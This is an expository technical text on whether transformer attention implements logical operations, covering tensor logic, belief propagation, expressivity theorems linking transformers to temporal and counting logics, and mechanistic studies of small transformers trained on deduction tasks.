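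*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes softmax attention in a way that fits this calculation better. It extends first-order logic with an "attention quantifier", which produces a weighted average over the positions that pass a filter, and keeps the ordinary "there exists" as a separate quantifier.

A later layer can't reliably tell whether someone has lived in an American town by checking whether the average is above zero, because softmax gives every token some weight. Suppose Ana has only ever lived in Lima, which gets a score of 4, and the text also mentions a hundred American towns with a score of 0. Lima gets 35% of the weight and the American towns share the other 65%, so the output is 0.65 although Ana has never lived in the USA. Now suppose she has lived in a hundred towns, all with a score of 4, and one of them is American. The output is then only 0.01 although she has lived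 in the USA, so no cut-off gives the right answer in both cases.

Larger scores solve the problem. With a score of 15 for Lima, the hundred American towns together receive about 0.003% of the weight. The existential reading is therefore defensible for heads with very sharp attention and a suitable layer after them. Longer texts need higher scores to keep the total weight on irrelevant tokens this small.

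### What the step function does

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language that writes logical rules and neural networks in the same notation. The logical side is Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. One of its rules might be that $x$ is an aunt of $z$ if $x$ is a sister of some $y$ who is a parent of $z$. With each relation written as a table of zeros and ones, the rule becomes

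$$A_{xz} = H\Big(\sum_y S_{xy}\,P_{yz}\Big)$$

where $A$, $S$ and $P$ are the tables for aunt, sister and parent. Each product is 1 if a particular $y$ satisfies both premises, and the sum counts how many do. The step function $H$ turns every positive number into 1 and leaves zero as it is. Domingos includes it because several $y$ may satisfy the premises, and the sum is then greater than 1.

Here, as in Zhang and colleagues' reading, multiplication is "and" and the sum belongs to "or". But the sum only gives a count, and the step function is needed to turn that count into a truth value.

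In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran such a rule on a biblical family tree with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent–child links. In each round, their program extended the known ancestor relations by one generation and then applied the step function. It stopped after 74 rounds with 33,945 relations. Without the step function, the entries would have grown from round to round because the program counted the same relations again. The experiment confirms the equation for Datalog but doesn't involve a transformer. On Chen's account, a transformer performs one round of deduction per layer, so it would need 74 layers for this rule.

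In tensor logic, attention takes two equations, one for the softmax weights and one for the weighted sum of the values. The second has the same products and sum as the aunt rule, but no step function. Softmax can't replace the step function, because it acts before the sum, on the weights, and raising one weight lowers the others. The step function acts only on the result of the sum, so counts of one and three American towns give the same answer.

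The competition breaks a basic property of Datalog, that a new fact never makes an earlier conclusion less true. If Ana moves to a fourth town, outside the USA, she has still lived in the USA, but the attention head's output drops from 0.33 to 0.25.

Domingos doesn't argue that transformers reason deductively. The notation, tensor logic, can also express convolutional networks, kernel machines and probabilistic graphical models, so we learn little about attention in particular from being able to write it this way. A tensor logic program has a temperature setting that controls how far similar objects share conclusions, and at zero its reasoning is purely deductive. Domingos contrasts this with language models, which may hallucinate even at a temperature of zero.

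### Coppola's belief propagation

Coppola interprets the whole transformer layer, not only attention. The comparison is with belief propagation, an algorithm for computing probabilities in a network of linked statements. In each round, every statement collects the current probabilities of its neighbours and uses them to update its own. For two neighbours with probabilities $m_0$ and $m_1$, the update is

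$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\text{logit}(m_0) + w_1\,\text{logit}(m_1) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $w_0$, $w_1$ and $b$ are weights of the feed-forward layer. Attention does the collecting and the feed-forward layer does the updating.

Coppola proved, with a machine-checked proof in Lean, that for every transformer with such sigmoid feed-forward layers, whatever its weights, there is a graph on which each layer performs one round of weighted belief propagation. In this graph, the tokens are the statements, the attention weights are the links, and the feed-forward weights determine how neighbours' probabilities combine.

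The formula limits the theorem's scope because it converts probabilities to logits before adding them, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix without converting them. With finite weights, an ordinary sigmoid layer cannot match the formula for every input, because the layer's output has a fixed ceiling below 1 and the formula's output can get arbitrarily close to 1. Many language models use functions such as ReLU or GELU instead of the sigmoid, and Coppola calls these "compatible" with belief propagation, not exact.

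One objection is that the theorem is trivial, since Coppola constructs the graph to match whatever the transformer computes. Coppola accepts that the proof is "definitional" but argues that identifying the transformer with belief propagation is still informative, because nobody designed it to run that algorithm, yet its parts match the algorithm's. The feed-forward layer computes the update exactly, attention collects the neighbours' probabilities, and the residual stream makes them all available before the update begins.

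This is a reasonable argument that the two algorithms resemble each other, but it does not support the claims about mechanism or explanation, because the theorem also holds for random weights.

Two further theorems are more relevant to reasoning. In the first, Coppola gives explicit weights for exact belief propagation on any graph that links statements in pairs. If the graph is a tree, repeated passes produce the correct probability of every statement. Each head in this construction attends to exactly one token and copies that neighbour's probability. Two heads per layer are always enough, and more complicated rules need more layers, whereas in the join-chain network the number of heads grows with the number of leaves. The second theorem is a converse: any sigmoid transformer that gives exact probabilities for every input must have these weights. Researchers could therefore look in trained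 models for heads that find their target by matching a single stored index.

Coppola also trained a standard transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random two-statement graphs. On 2,000 new graphs, the model's probabilities were off by less than 0.001 on average. Coppola concedes that, because the model used ReLU, its internal steps need not be those of belief propagation. The model's input was a table of numbers, not text containing rules.

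### Coppola's "and" and "or"

Coppola titles one subsection "Attention is AND" and assigns "or" to the feed-forward layer in the next. In the example, Coppola uses two premises, that Jack likes Jill (probability 0.8) and that Jill likes Jack (0.4), to infer whether they will date. One head copies 0.8 into the vector of the token for the date, and another copies 0.4 into a different part of that vector. According to Coppola, the "and" is the presence of both numbers before the feed-forward layer runs, not something inside either head.

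Needing both inputs is a much weaker condition than logical "and", which must also be false when either input is false. Any operation with two inputs needs both of them, so by the weaker standard even addition would count as "and".

The feed-forward layer then combines the two numbers, with $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$. The table compares its result with the exact probabilities of "and" and "or" for independent premises.

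| Probabilities of the premises | Exact "and" | Exact "or" | Coppola's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The update is close to "or" when both premises are likely, close to "and" when Jill almost certainly doesn't like Jack, and close to neither in the first row. Coppola defines "or" in a special sense, as a conclusion drawn from the collected evidence, and acknowledges that the formula also contains an "and". But the update is the sigmoid of a sum of two logits, which is the same formula that Chen derives as an approximation of "and".

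### Rules, implications and roles

Three other accounts place logic in attention without treating tokens as objects that have or lack a property.

*Implementing Derivations of Definite Logic Programs with Self-Attention Networks* (Phan and Yamamoto, 2024) uses attention to look up rules. The query is a list of goals still to be proved. Each key is the conclusion of a rule, and its value lists the rule's premises. If the goal is "Ana is a citizen", attention finds the rule with that conclusion and returns "Ana was born in Boston" and "Boston is in the USA" as the new goals. Repeating this over several layers gives backward chaining, which succeeds if only "true" is left on the list.

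The sum here runs over rules and collects goals that must all be proved, so it works as an "and". When there are several goals, the weights are fractions, and a step function after attention restores them to 1. The construction replaces softmax with a version that puts all the weight on the highest scores. It also allows only one rule per conclusion, which leaves no room for alternative proofs, and its rules have no variables. The result shows only that a modified attention layer can perform these derivations when someone supplies the right matrices, though Phan and Yamamoto believe it shows an implicit power of logical inference in language models.

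They also describe a forward-chaining version, with the premises in the keys and the conclusions in the values. Each premise of a rule with $M$ premises gets a weight of $1/M$, so the attention score for the rule is the fraction of its premises that are true. The score reaches 1 only if all of them are true, so this version computes the "and" in the score, before summing over the values.

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, interpret attention as modus ponens, but in an architecture of their own. It uses linear attention, which has no softmax. This makes it possible to rearrange the formula:

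$$\sum_{\tau}(q\cdot k_\tau)\,v_\tau = \Big(\sum_{\tau} v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The left side compares the query with every earlier token $\tau$. The right side adds up the earlier tokens into a single table, then applies it to the query. Each entry in the table links one coordinate of the query to one coordinate of the output. Kosowski and colleagues treat this entry as the strength of an implication from fact $i$ to fact $j$. If belief in $i$ has strength $X(i)$ and the implication has strength $\sigma(i,j)$, then $j$ gains support of $X(i)\,\sigma(i,j)$.

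In Ana's case, earlier sentences might strengthen the link from "born in Boston" to "US citizen". A later token with "born in Boston" active would then gain support for "US citizen". The rule here comes from the text, whereas in the citizenship example from Chen it comes from training. Softmax prevents this rearrangement because it takes the exponential of each query-key product, so the query can no longer be moved outside the sum over tokens. The account therefore does not apply directly to ordinary transformers.

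Kosowski and colleagues are also more cautious than the language of modus ponens suggests. They write that an entry in the table is a bias towards considering a particular implication next, rather than a logical value that is true or false. They leave open how far their rules amount to programming in logic.

*Attention as Binding* treats attention as variable binding and uses no logical connectives. Queries and keys represent roles, such as "birthplace of Ana", and values represent what fills them, such as "Boston". Attention retrieves the filler of a role, and the residual stream holds many such pairs added together. This works best when the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles to each other and each query picks out few tokens, because otherwise the retrieved vector mixes several fillers. Deduction requires binding, since the citizenship rule can't be applied until something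 substitutes Ana for $x$ and Boston for $y$. But a system can bind variables without drawing conclusions, as a database does.

The table sets out how the accounts differ.

| Account | What the numbers stand for | What the weighted sum does | Where the "and" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join-chain network | probabilities | "or" over tokens | weight times value |
| FOLNet | logits | "and" over premises | the sum |
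| Tensor logic (Datalog rules) | zeros and ones | counts, then a step function gives "or" | multiplication |
| Belief propagation | probabilities, added as logits | collects neighbours' beliefs | both beliefs present in one vector |
| Rule lookup | goals still to prove | collects goals that must all hold | the sum |
| Dragon Hatchling | strengths of beliefs and implications | adds up support for a conclusion | belief times implication |
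| Variable binding | roles and their fillers | retrieves a filler | nowhere |

### Why one sum can pass for both "and" and "or"

The clash between Chen and Coppola has a simple mathematical cause. "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. We can therefore get "or" from "and" by negating both inputs, applying "and", and negating the result. For logits, negation is a change of sign. If addition were the right operation for "and", then "or" would be

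$$-\big((-a)+(-b)\big) = a+b$$

which is addition again. So anyone who uses a sum of logits for "and" must also accept it for "or". But the two connectives give different answers whenever one premise is true and the other false, so the sum cannot be correct for both, and nothing in the formula favours one over the other. The same argument applies to any weighted average of logits with fixed weights. It doesn't apply to the minimum, because the same steps turn the minimum into the maximum, as they should.

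FOLNet and the join-chain network disagree because one adds logits and the other adds probabilities. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so if multiplying probabilities represents "and", adding their logarithms does too. For an unlikely statement, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability (−4.60 and −4.61 at 1%), so the sum of logits in Chen's derivation approximates "and" well when the premises are improbable. Adding plain probabilities approximates "or" instead, and this approximation, the union bound, is also most accurate when the probabilities are small.

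Both accounts of addition can therefore be right, one for probabilities and the other for logits, but not about the same head in a trained model, because its values can't be both probabilities and logits of the same statements. The formula for attention doesn't specify which the values are, so training might produce probabilities in some heads, logits in others, and neither in most.

### Can the readings be reconciled?

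The logical readings come closest to agreeing when a head puts all its weight on one token and so only copies that token's value. "Some" and "every" then coincide, and the copied value is the neighbour's probability in the belief-propagation account and the filler in the binding account. In all these accounts, attention selects a relevant item and brings its content to where the model uses it. Shin and Matzinger likewise expected attention to bring words together and the feed-forward layer to analyse them logically. Selecting and moving content is useful for deduction, but it is not specific to logic.

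Attention can do more if its weights depend on the values, as when Ana's token attended to whichever parent was less likely to be a citizen. *ANDRE* (2026), a system that learns logical rules from examples, uses attention to compute a soft minimum for "and" and a soft maximum for "or". On four simple functions, these operators followed the true minimum and maximum more closely than the usual products of probabilities did.

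Suppose one of the three towns where Ana has lived is in the USA. If a head gives that town a score of 5 and the others 0, the American town gets almost all the weight and the output is 0.99, close to 1, the right answer for "some". If a second head gives it −5 instead, it gets almost no weight and the output is 0.003, close to 0, the right answer for "every". If a third head gives all the towns equal scores, the output is the proportion that are American, 0.33. The three heads differ only in their scores, which come from the learned query and key matrices, so those matrices determine which quantifier a head approximates, if any.

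Attention can therefore take the form of several logical operations, but only under extra assumptions about units, weights and the layers that follow. The claim that attention resembles a logic operator is true in this sense, but it is weak because it doesn't identify a particular operation that a transformer must be performing. A derivation of "and" is weaker evidence when an equally plausible derivation gives "or".

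The accounts make different predictions about trained heads. A researcher could give a model a text that lists three towns outside the USA where Ana has lived, replace them with American towns one at a time, and measure how strongly a head's output represents "has lived in the USA". In a head that computes "some", the measurement would jump at the first American town and then stay level. In one that computes "every", it would stay low until the last town changed. In one that averages, it would rise in equal steps. If the head only fetches the names of the towns, its output would change each time without representing the conclusion, which would first appear after a feed-forward layer.

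## What do theorems linking transformers to formal logic show?

These theorems show which patterns a transformer could detect in a text, by matching each type of transformer with a logic that describes the same patterns. In the proofs, attention acts as a quantifier, such as "some earlier token" or "most tokens", and the feed-forward layers compute "and", "or" and "not". Which logic matches depends heavily on assumptions about softmax and rounding, and some assumptions lead to a surprisingly weak logic.

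### A formula for the whole network

In these theorems, a transformer reads a string of symbols and outputs yes or no, and the theorems describe which sets of strings can get a yes. A logical formula also picks out a set of strings, the ones it is true of. For example, $\exists i\; a(i)$ means that some position $i$ holds an "a", so it is true of "bba" and false of "bbb". The strongest theorems show that transformers of a given type pick out exactly the same sets of strings as the formulas of a particular logic.

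A single transformer with fixed weights has to give the right answer for strings of every length. Without this condition the question would be too easy, because a large enough network could memorise the answers for all strings up to a given length.

Chen and Coppola give a logical meaning to the numbers inside a transformer, but the formulas in these theorems describe only the whole network's answers. The same formula therefore describes any two networks that give the same answers, even if they compute them in different ways. Checking that a formula is true of a string also isn't deduction. A transformer that checks whether a text contains the words "born in Boston" evaluates a formula without concluding anything about Ana.

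### Two small examples

The first task is to decide, at each position, whether an "a" occurred earlier. Suppose a head attends only to the earlier position with the highest score, and that a token's score and value are both 1 if it is an "a" and 0 otherwise. In the string "babb", the first token has nothing to attend to and gets 0. The second can attend only to a "b" and also gets 0. The third and fourth attend to the "a" and get 1. The output 0, 0, 1, 1 is correct at every position.

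This head computes "some" because its scores depend on the property it detects, as did the scores of the earlier head that favoured the American town.

The second task is to decide whether most tokens are "a". If the query and key matrices are zero, every pair of tokens has the same score, so softmax gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. With the same values as before, the output is the fraction of tokens that are "a". For "abaab" this is 3/5, and a feed-forward layer can check that it exceeds 1/2. Logicians write this condition with a majority quantifier, $\mathsf{M}i\; a(i)$, or by comparing two counts, $\#[a] > \#[b]$.

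### Hard attention and linear temporal logic

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2024) studies transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position, as in the first example. Their masking is strict, so a token can't attend to itself, and they have no position embeddings, the vectors that tell most transformers where each token is. The paper proves that these transformers recognize exactly the languages that linear temporal logic can define.

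Linear temporal logic treats the positions in a string as moments in time and describes the string from one of those positions. Its main operator is "since". The formula "b since a" is true at a position if there is an earlier "a" and every token between that "a" and the position is a "b". The logic can express many conditions on the order of tokens, but it can't express that a string has an even number of "a"s, or that it has more "a"s than "b"s.

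To turn a formula into a transformer, the proof gives each part of the formula its own coordinate in the token vectors, which is 1 at positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. Attention computes "since", and the feed-forward layers compute the other operators. For the feed-forward layers, Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, write "not $x$" as $1-x$ and "$x$ or $y$" as $x + \text{ReLU}(y-x)$, which equals the larger of $x$ and $y$.

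This supports the resemblance claim better than Chen's derivation of "and" does, but for a different operation. Here attention evaluates a condition on other positions, much like Zhang and colleagues' "there exists", and the feed-forward layer computes conjunction.

Small changes to the set-up affect what hard-attention transformers can express. If tokens can attend to themselves, the transformers can no longer distinguish "ab" from "aab". Position embeddings and each extra layer add expressive power.

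### What rounding does to soft attention

Real transformers use softmax and store numbers with a limited number of bits. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text gets longer, very small attention weights round to zero. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that with $p$ bits, at most $2^{2^p}$ weights can be above zero. If a head spreads its attention equally over every token in a long enough text, all of its weights therefore round to zero.

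*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies the exact logic for this case, again with strict masking and no position embeddings. That logic is a fragment of linear temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

Even our first example now takes two layers. Take an extreme case, in which a weight of a half already rounds to zero. A head that divides its weight equally among all earlier "a"s then works only if there is exactly one. Li and Cotterell's construction repairs the errors as follows:

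| Step | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head: is there an earlier "a"? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer: mark each "a" where the first head output 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: is there an earlier mark? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layer: first head "or" second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at the last two positions because each has two earlier "a"s. But only the second "a" in a string ever gets a mark, so the second head never divides its weight.

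The logic is too weak to express that the last token is an "a", though it can express that the first token is, since this means that there was an "a" with nothing before it. Li and Cotterell proved that these transformers are equivalent to automata that never return to a state after leaving it, but an automaton that tracks the latest token has to switch back and forth between states. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) offer an intuition for this in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, which is that a transformer keeps adding keys and values to its memory as it reads and can't remove any.

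Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one training run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five tested languages that the logic can define, but no run did so on the languages outside it. The best runs scored 64.8% at checking whether the last token was a particular symbol and 52.1% on parity, which means deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network without attention, reached 100% on every language.

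These results fit the theorem, but rounding can't have caused the failures. The test strings were short enough for a head to attend to every token without any weight rounding to zero.

LSTMs, which have no attention here, learned more of the logical patterns on these tasks than transformers did. This also counts against the claim that self-attention, as a logic operator, explains why transformers reason well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to transformers in everyday use, which usually have position embeddings, unlike the ones tested.

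Merrill and Sabharwal consider fixed precision too pessimistic a model. They calculate that one common 16-bit number format lets a head spread its weight evenly over about $10^8$ tokens, and another over about $10^{42}$, far more than any text contains. They therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Every such transformer, they proved, has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with majority quantifiers. One sentence in this logic is

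$$\mathsf{M}i\; a(i) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{M}j\; b(j) \;\wedge\; \neg\exists k,\ell\; \big(a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big)$$

It requires at least half the tokens to be "a", at least half to be "b", and no "b" to come before an "a". This picks out strings like "aaabbb".

The theorem shows that transformers can be translated into sentences of this logic, but not the reverse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many of these sentences have no equivalent transformer. The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on what transformers can do, without showing that they can do everything within that limit.

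### Why soft attention is better at counting

One kind of transformer, with attention closer to ordinary softmax, exactly matches a language based on counting. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced this language, C-RASP, in which the only way to use information from other positions is to count how many so far meet some condition. A program can add and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP matches transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

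In C-RASP, "some" is a special case of counting: an "a" has occurred if the number of "a"s is at least 1. Conditions can also be nested. "There is a 'b' with an 'a' before it" becomes

$$\#\big[\,b \wedge (\#[a] \geq 1)\,\big] \geq 1$$

This formula has depth two because one count is inside another. The match between programs and transformers preserves depth, so each level of nesting takes one layer.

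Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang used this to prove that extra layers add power. Their test languages consist of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks, such as "aabbba" with three. A transformer with $k$ layers can recognise strings of $k+2$ blocks but not of $k+3$. Trained models came close to this prediction. One-layer models scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four. Two-layer models scored 100% on four blocks and 51% on five. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but ten-layer models scored only 62%.

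The depth theorem is a precise counterpart to Chen's idea that each layer performs one round of deduction, but the steps in the theorem are nested conditions on the order of tokens rather than applications of rules.

Soft attention is better suited to counting tokens than to detecting whether one exists. In a text of 1,000 tokens, uniform attention outputs 0.001 if there is one "a" and 0 if there is none. With 600 "a"s it outputs 0.6, and with 400 it outputs 0.4. The difference between one and none shrinks as the text grows, while the difference between 60% and 40% stays the same. A near tie, such as 501 against 499, is about as hard to distinguish as one against none. To find a single "a" in a long text, a head has to give it a much higher score than the other tokens, as in the example of Lima and the hundred American towns. Hard attention can find one "a" in a text of any length, but it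 can't compare large numbers because each head attends to only one token.

Numerical precision also affects which kind of counting is possible. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original transformer design for translation, in which one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. With soft attention, floating-point numbers and no position embeddings, these models can recognise strings with exactly five "a"s but not strings with more "a"s than "b"s. With unlimited precision and a slightly different form of attention, they can recognise the second kind of string but not the first.

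With unlimited precision, the model can get only proportions from averages, so it can't tell five "a"s among ten tokens from fifty among a hundred. With floating-point numbers, adding more copies of the same number to a sum eventually stops changing it, so the model can count only up to some limit. In either case, the model ignores the order of its input, so it couldn't distinguish "Ben employs Clara" from "Clara employs Ben". This rules out most deduction about relations.

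### One behaviour, two logics

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that fixed-precision transformers are equivalent to a restricted form of the counting logic C-RASP, as well as to Li and Cotterell's past-only logic. The two logics define the same sets of strings, but formulas in the restricted C-RASP can be exponentially shorter.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a string of 1,000 "a"s. A formula describing this string in the past-only logic has to nest the operator 1,000 times, so it translates into a transformer with 1,000 layers. The counting formula translates into one layer, and in experiments one layer is enough.

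This limits what the theorems can show about the mechanism. A network's answers fit both logics equally well, so we can't tell from them which logic, if either, resembles its internal steps. The number of layers is at most weak evidence for counting.

### What attention gains from looking one token back

Some heads in practical models can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) proves that adding such heads to a fixed-precision transformer adds a second operator, "yesterday", meaning "at the previous position". The model can then check whether the last token is an "a". Local heads alone would be much weaker, since they can attend only to the end of a text. The combination is still weaker than full linear temporal logic. It can recognise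 balanced brackets without nesting, such as "()()", but not brackets nested up to two deep.

A window of one token was best for these local heads, in theory and in tests on formal languages. It also gave the lowest prediction error on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This suggests that a change in logical power can affect how well a transformer predicts ordinary text, although that isn't a test of reasoning.

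The table lists the exact matches.

| Transformer | Matching logic | Example it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| One position per head, strict masking | linear temporal logic | more "a"s than "b"s |
| Soft attention, fixed precision, strict masking | past operator only | the last token is "a" |
| The same, with added local heads | past and "yesterday" | balanced brackets nested up to two deep |
| Soft attention, rounding only outside attention, masking | counting (C-RASP) | an even number of "a"s |
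| Encoder–decoder, soft attention, floating-point numbers | counts up to a limit | the first input token is "a" |

None of these models has position embeddings. The results also concern yes-or-no answers, whereas language models predict the next token. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) found that most results carry over, but fixed-precision soft attention becomes somewhat more powerful when the model generates a string token by token.

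### Where the relation between tokens goes

A head that follows the relation "was born in" has to attend from Ana's token to Boston and from Ben's to Lima, so its target must depend on which token is attending. C-RASP can only count tokens that meet a condition, and that condition can't depend on the attending token.

If the numbers of possible people and birthplaces are fixed, a C-RASP program can get around this by looking up the answer to every possible question and then selecting the right one, but the program can become very large. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) constructed a series of lookup tasks for which the size of the C-RASP program grows exponentially with the task's parameter, while the width needed by a single softmax head grows only linearly. Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that the hard-attention heads they studied can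 also do without scores that depend on the attending token, but that the equivalent program may then be exponentially larger.

Matching queries with keys is the part of attention that most resembles a relation in a logical rule. It often adds nothing to what these models can express in principle, but it lets a much smaller network do the same job. Theorems that don't account for network size don't show this benefit, which may well matter more in practice than added expressive power.

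### Being able to express a solution and learning it

Altabaa and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on each of 19 tasks to compare seven theories of what transformers can do, including star-free languages (the linear temporal logic result) and C-RASP. C-RASP made the most correct predictions, 16 out of 19, and the star-free theory made 15. Across the theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy.

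The transformers learned majority, which hard-attention theories rule out. They failed on parity even for strings of eight symbols, with accuracy on the training examples staying between 49.7% and 59.1%. C-RASP correctly predicts this failure, but probably for the wrong reason. Lin and Barcelo note that a softmax transformer with position embeddings can express parity, yet training rarely finds that solution. One proposed reason is that changing any single symbol changes the answer, which makes good solutions hard for gradient descent to reach.

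A variant of parity shows the same thing within C-RASP. For any fixed $k$, C-RASP can express "an even number of 'a's, and at most $k$ of them", but transformers fail to extend this pattern to longer strings, even for $k = 50$. Zetzsche and colleagues' explanation is that the number of training examples needed may grow exponentially with $k$.

Two of the tasks in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison come close to deduction. In one, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and return what came after it. Harder versions chain two or three of these lookups. Most of the theories predict that all versions are easy. The small transformers learned single lookups at every input length tested, but they learned two chained lookups only for the shortest inputs and did not learn three at all.

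The other task is to decide whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another. If every rule has a single premise, as in "if A then B", this is the same as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a fact by a chain of rules. All the applicable theories predict that a transformer of fixed depth can't do this for arbitrarily many points, although some of the predictions depend on conjectures in complexity theory. The trained models failed with only eight points. At that size, it is more likely that they didn't learn a solution than that they couldn't express one. The same models also failed to learn whether a given arrow was present until the researchers gave them feedback on every arrow, not only on the final answer.

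Li and Cotterell (2025) tested whether a simple linear classifier could tell from a trained transformer's internal vectors which state the matching automaton was in. It could for two languages that the past-only logic can define, but not for one outside it. This shows that the trained models kept track of the right information, but not that their heads followed the steps of the proof.

The results for large language models are even harder to reconcile with the claim that self-attention's logical power explains why transformers reason well. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of these models without intermediate reasoning, and all failed on majority and on looking up an item by its position once the inputs were long enough. Small transformers trained on just those tasks had learned both. Both kinds of model use self-attention, so its logical power can't explain the difference. GPT-5 solved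 most of the tasks when it could reason before answering. This is consistent with proofs, cited in Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), that chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful.

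## Do small transformers trained on deduction learn to apply rules?

Some small transformers learn to apply rules. In one trained to find paths through trees, each attention layer after the first applies one rule backward from the goal, and interventions confirm this. But these rules have only one premise, so applying a rule means finding an item and copying it. When the task is to decide whether a statement follows from rules with several premises, transformers tend to learn statistical shortcuts unless the data and training targets discourage them.

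### High accuracy from shortcuts

In 2020, Peter Clark and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic problems that listed facts and if-then rules in English and asked whether a statement followed. The models were right 99% of the time. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Vompa and Tammet count this among the first demonstrations that transformers could act as approximate theorem provers, even for proofs longer than those in training. Clark and colleagues left open whether the models were reasoning.

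*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Honghua Zhang et al., 2022) tested the transformer BERT on problems made up of facts, Horn clauses and a query. It showed that BERT could solve every one of these problems with suitable weights. After training, BERT was almost perfect on new problems from the generator that had produced its training data, but it failed on problems from other generators. The rules of logic are the same for every generator, so a model that applied them should have done well on all of the problems.

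Vompa and Tammet used the same generators. One, Rule-Priority, picks facts, rules and a query at random, then uses forward chaining to check whether the query is provable. Another, Label-Priority, first assigns each statement a truth value, then generates rules consistent with those values, along with some distracting ones.

Problems like these contain shortcuts because adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. If the rules are random, a query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are many rules, especially if many have the query as their conclusion. The table shows how strongly some simple counts correlate with the right answer in Vompa and Tammet's data before they tried to remove the shortcuts.

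| Count | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| appearances of the query | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A model trained on Rule-Priority problems could do fairly well by answering "provable" whenever the query appears often. On Label-Priority problems this shortcut doesn't help, and favoring "provable" when a problem has many facts lowers accuracy. Vompa and Tammet's plainest eight-layer model, trained on Rule-Priority problems, scored 87.9% on new problems of that kind but 56.8% on Label-Priority problems, where guessing scores about 50%.

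### A transformer that chains backward

In *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths through binary trees. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then one of the tree's end points as the goal, and then the root. The model has to write out the path from the root to the goal, not just answer yes or no. If we read each edge from A to B as the rule "if A then B", the path is a proof of the goal from the root.

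The hard part is choosing the one branch at each fork that leads to the goal. The model has to do this in a single pass through its layers, without writing down a search. Working backward from the goal is simpler than exploring every branch forward from the root, because each node has only one parent.

The model had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The training set contained only a small fraction of all possible trees, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

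For example, a small tree might have the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and C→G, where R is the root and G is the goal. The model is at R and has to choose between A and B.

| Layer | What the head adds at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G, the goal |
| 2 | C, the parent of G |
| 3 | A, the parent of C |
| 4 | R, the parent of A |

The last position now holds the chain from G up to R, and the node just below R in that chain is A, the correct choice.

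The first layer also copies the first token of each edge into the position of the second, so the "C" in A→C now carries both names. In each later layer, the head at the last position uses the node it has just reached as its query, attends to the edge that ends in that node, and copies the name of the node where the edge begins. Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that do this deduction heads.

This is almost the rule lookup that Phan and Yamamoto built by hand, but here the model learned it through gradient descent. Their construction allows only one rule per conclusion, which is enough for a tree because every node has only one parent.

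Brinkmann and colleagues first checked what information the model stores at each position. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. One probe tried to identify the complete edge from the vector at the edge's second token. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. Another probe tried to identify the goal from the vectors at positions along the path, and its score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

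A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also intervened on the model, using a form of activation patching called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two edges above the goal, its output on one tree should be replaceable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that position. They made such swaps for each head, and for paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its advantage over uniform guessing.

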